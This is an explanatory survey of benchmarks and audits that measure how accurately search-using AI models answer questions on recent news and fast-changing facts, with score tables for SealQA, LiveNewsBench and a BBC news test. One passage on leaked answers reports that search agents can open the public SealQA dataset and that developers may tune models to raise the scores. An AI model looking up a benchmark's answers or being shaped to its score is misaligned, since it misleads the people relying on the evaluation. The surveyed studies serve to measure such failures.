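Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy on Seal-0. o3 scored 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high, while o4-mini fell from 6.3% at low to 4.5% at high. Pham and colleagues suspect that when search results are poor, reasoning over them for longer makes a model more likely to be misled. But o4-mini's drop was from seven correct answers to five, which is too small to show that longer reasoning does harm. In BlindToChange, more effort helped, mainly because it made agents more likely to search at all.

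### How people did on the same questions

Five graduate-level researchers who hadn't helped write the benchmark tried 50 of the Seal-Hard questions, with free use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% correct, and the best scored 64.0%, compared with 28.0% for o3. They then received five pages per question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. Their average rose only to 50.4%, so finding the right page was only part of the difficulty.

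GPT-5 was not in the comparison, but its 63.8% on all of Seal-Hard suggests it would have beaten the average participant. A low score on a hard benchmark therefore doesn't mean a person would do better. The best agent also beat people in LiveBrowseComp. In Synthetic Web, however, people did far better on a sample of the questions than any agent did on the full set.

### SealQA scores in late 2026

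Scores on Seal-0 have risen since GPT-5. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents two open search agents and compares them with other models. The larger agent, Bathys 27B, had the highest Seal-0 score in the comparison, 65.77%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about 60 times as large, scored 61.26%, a difference of five questions.

After a first attempt, Bathys checks whether its reasoning is consistent and whether the evidence supports its answer, and starts again if not. Without this check, the 27B agent scored 62.16%. The final stage of training made a bigger difference, since the agent scored 49.55% before it.

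The comparison lists no Seal-0 scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, and their developers have since released stronger models. The best current systems may therefore score above 65.77%.

Part of the rise may also come from leaked answers. SealQA's questions and answers are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets and models, where a search agent can find them. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after releasing the benchmark and acknowledge that they couldn't prevent it from opening the dataset. Their paper also prints sample questions with answers and explanations. According to Pham and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek, Kimi and Google's Gemini have used the benchmark, so some developers may have chosen changes to their models partly because those changes raised their SealQA scores.

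Chen and colleagues blocked all Hugging Face pages during their tests. They also blocked searches and pages that named the benchmark, and results that reproduced most of a question or revealed its answer. These measures can't remove answers that a model learned in training. Most of the competitors' scores were reported by their own developers, who may have used weaker protections or none.

### Reference answers that expire

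Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested newer models on fast-changing facts. They took questions from SealQA and two other sets, FreshQA and InfoDeepSeek. The percentages correspond to 144 questions, 64 of them from SealQA. The scores with search at high reasoning effort, and without search for comparison, were:

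| Model | FreshQA | InfoDeepSeek | SealQA | All questions | All questions, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 54.7 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 64.5 | 56.2 | 64.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.5 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 49.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.4 | 22.6 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 16.7 |

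Seal-Hard also has 64 fast-changing questions, so these are probably the same ones. If they are, GPT-5.4 got only one more right than GPT-5 did in the earlier test. But the web and some of the correct answers changed between the two tests, so the newer model may have improved more than this suggests.

The researchers also checked the reference answers by hand. In 76% of the cases where the reference answer was at fault, the true answer had changed since the reference was written. In another 10%, the page cited for the reference answer no longer supported it.

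For example, SealQA includes a question about how many offices Google has opened in the Asia-Pacific, Africa and Middle East regions since the start of 2022. The reference answer is 11, because a Wikipedia page listed 23 offices at that time and 34 when the researchers wrote the question. If Google opens another office, the correct answer becomes 12. Until someone updates the reference answer, the benchmark will count 12 as wrong and reward an agent that relied on an obsolete page. Pham and colleagues record a review date for each question and have committed to updating the answers.

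### New questions about recent news

*LiveNewsBench* reduces leaks and expired answers by replacing its questions every few months. A language model writes each question from several news articles about one event and leaves out questions whose answers may change. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent finds recent information, but it's less suited to testing whether it rejects a page that was once correct.

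The main results cover 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. One of the researchers had reviewed each question that passed the automatic checks and rejected about 15% of them. Accuracy ranged from 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90.0% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search.

The search tools made a large difference to scores. GPT-5.2 scored higher with OpenAI's tools (90.0%) than with the researchers' (74.0%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower with Anthropic's tools (40.0%) than with the researchers' (82.0%). The researchers couldn't determine why, because the companies reveal little about how their tools work and the number of searches was not controlled. Some low scores had nothing to do with web pages. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 48.0%, but in 44% of cases it failed to write its search commands in the required format.

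The permitted number of searches also affected the results:

| Model | One search | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 |

With five searches, Claude was 21.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini. With seven, it was 7.5 points behind.

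Without internet access, the models scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. Some of their correct answers were good guesses, for example that the CIA had attacked a dock in Venezuela. Memory helped much more on SealQA. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46.5% of Seal-Hard questions correctly without internet access, more than o3 did with search.

### Questions about the day's news

The highest scores come from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on ordinary news between 9 and 22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 questions, each with five possible answers, from BBC articles in six languages. The models answered with their providers' own search switched on, usually within a day of the article's publication. They gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

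Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a small advantage because it wrote the questions.

The answer options made the test easier. Without search, the models chose correctly 51% to 61% of the time on questions about the US and Canada, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. When the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options on one day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without them. Everyday use is closer to the test without options, because users usually just type a question.

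All six models did worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models found English sources that gave 10% to 12%. The BBC's Hindi service also covers more local news, which was harder for the models in every language. All requests came from US servers, which may have made English results more likely.

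Suzgun and colleagues could not arrange for people to answer the same questions in time, so it is unclear how a careful reader with a search engine would have done. Access to the BBC may also have affected the results. The BBC restricts automated access to its pages, and AI companies differ in how closely they comply. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none.

### Whether agents fail to find evidence or to use it

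Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors in the daily-news test into eight types. The main ones were:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient content | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| Replaced the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
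| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |

Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of the errors, the sum of the first two types, to retrieval. By contrast, Hu and colleagues find that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often fail because conflicting pages distract them, even when they have the evidence they need.

Hu and colleagues ran two tests on each failure. They first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only the correct pages and asked the question again. If the model still failed, they attributed the error to interpretation. If it succeeded, they added the other pages from the original search, and if it then failed, they attributed the error to distraction.

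The studies disagree partly because they counted errors differently. Suzgun and colleagues gave each error one label. When the search missed the evidence, Hu and colleagues added the missing pages themselves and still ran their second test, so one failure could count against both retrieval and reasoning. A more accurate search would not have fixed such a case, because the model still answered wrongly when it had the right page.

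The second type in the daily-news table is also hard to classify. An agent that reads a figure of about 10% to 12% of sailors has failed to find the BBC's figure, but it has also accepted a source without checking whether it measures the same thing. Without this type, retrieval would account for 38.8% of the errors. All three language models agreed on only 54.5% of the labels. Some of these "errors" may also be legitimate disagreements between sources. In one question, the BBC article said the border between India and Bangladesh was 2,500 miles long, while the standard figure is 4,096 kilometres, or about 2,545 miles. The two figures corresponded to different answer options, and only the BBC's counted as correct.

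The questions also differ in what makes them hard. A detail from one local news article is hard to find but usually easy to read once found. Searches for SealQA's questions return many conflicting pages, and the questions often require counting or comparing. When Pham and colleagues gave older models only pages that supported the correct answer, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. Finding a fare in a parish council's table is more like finding the local news detail, while finding the fare for a famous ferry with dozens of copied fares online is more like answering a SealQA question.

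### Questions that contain a mistake

Users often misremember details, so Suzgun and colleagues also altered one fact in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. For example, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine people who died as a group of friends and guides. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one answer option repeated the description of the dead. A sixth option was that there was too little information to answer.

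| Model | Correct on altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four models had answered between 88% and 96% of the ordinary questions correctly. In its reasoning, Claude often identified the mistake, but it still chose one of the wrong options. It might have told the user about the mistake in a normal conversation, so its score of 46% may understate how useful its answers would be. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases, so its user would have had no warning in those cases.

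The researchers altered every question deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in everyday use. It covered only four days and one language.

### Audits on propaganda and false claims

Public assistants can behave differently from the same models in a benchmark, because companies add their own instructions, filters and search tools. In an NPR and NewsGuard test published in August 2026, chatbots resisted foreign falsehoods better than AI summaries did. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots were also less likely than search engines to pass on false stories from China, Iran and Russia uncritically.

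This comparison depends heavily on what counts as passing a story on, because a chatbot can state that a claim is false, while a search engine mostly returns links that its user has to judge. The questions also all concerned stories that NewsGuard had already identified as false. Reliable pages debunking those stories may already have existed, whereas an agent that finds a new story in a data void has no such pages to draw on.

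The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. In an analysis published on 28 August, it found that multiple models gave misinformation both before and after it had published articles about the claims. A data void could explain the earlier errors, but at least one reliable page existed by the time of the later ones. The search engine may not yet have indexed that page or may have ranked it too low, or the model may have relied on another source.

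### An audit on shopping

Wrong answers to shopping questions can directly cost users money. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports a test by the company Podqi that covered about 151 brands, from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions included where to buy a brand and which regional websites it had. Podqi classed a site as risky if it impersonated a real shop, used the name of a defunct one or sold counterfeits. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

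Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the user against it. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site.

Small brands and questions about regional websites produced the most risky results, as one would expect if scam shops fill data voids.

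### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The same model's accuracy can vary widely between tests. With search, GPT-5 correctly answered 85.0% of the daily-news questions, 63.8% of Seal-Hard, 43.2% of Seal-0 and 19% of the news questions with an altered fact. Scores from different tests therefore can't be used to compare the accuracy of two assistants.

The counting rules also differ. Podqi's 8% for ChatGPT is the share of answers that showed a risky site, even with a warning, while GPT-5's 15% error rate on the daily news is the share of questions for which it chose the wrong one of five options. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT is more reliable about shopping than about news.

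Even a fair comparison on hard questions can mislead someone choosing an assistant for everyday use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a user's questions are hard. Agent A gets 2% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones wrong. Agent B gets 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Their everyday error rates are

A: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%,
B: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 6.8%.

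A benchmark of only hard questions would rank agent B first, although this user would get more wrong answers from it. B would make fewer errors if more than about 13% of the questions were hard. A cyclist planning a tour of small islands might well ask a higher share of hard questions than that.
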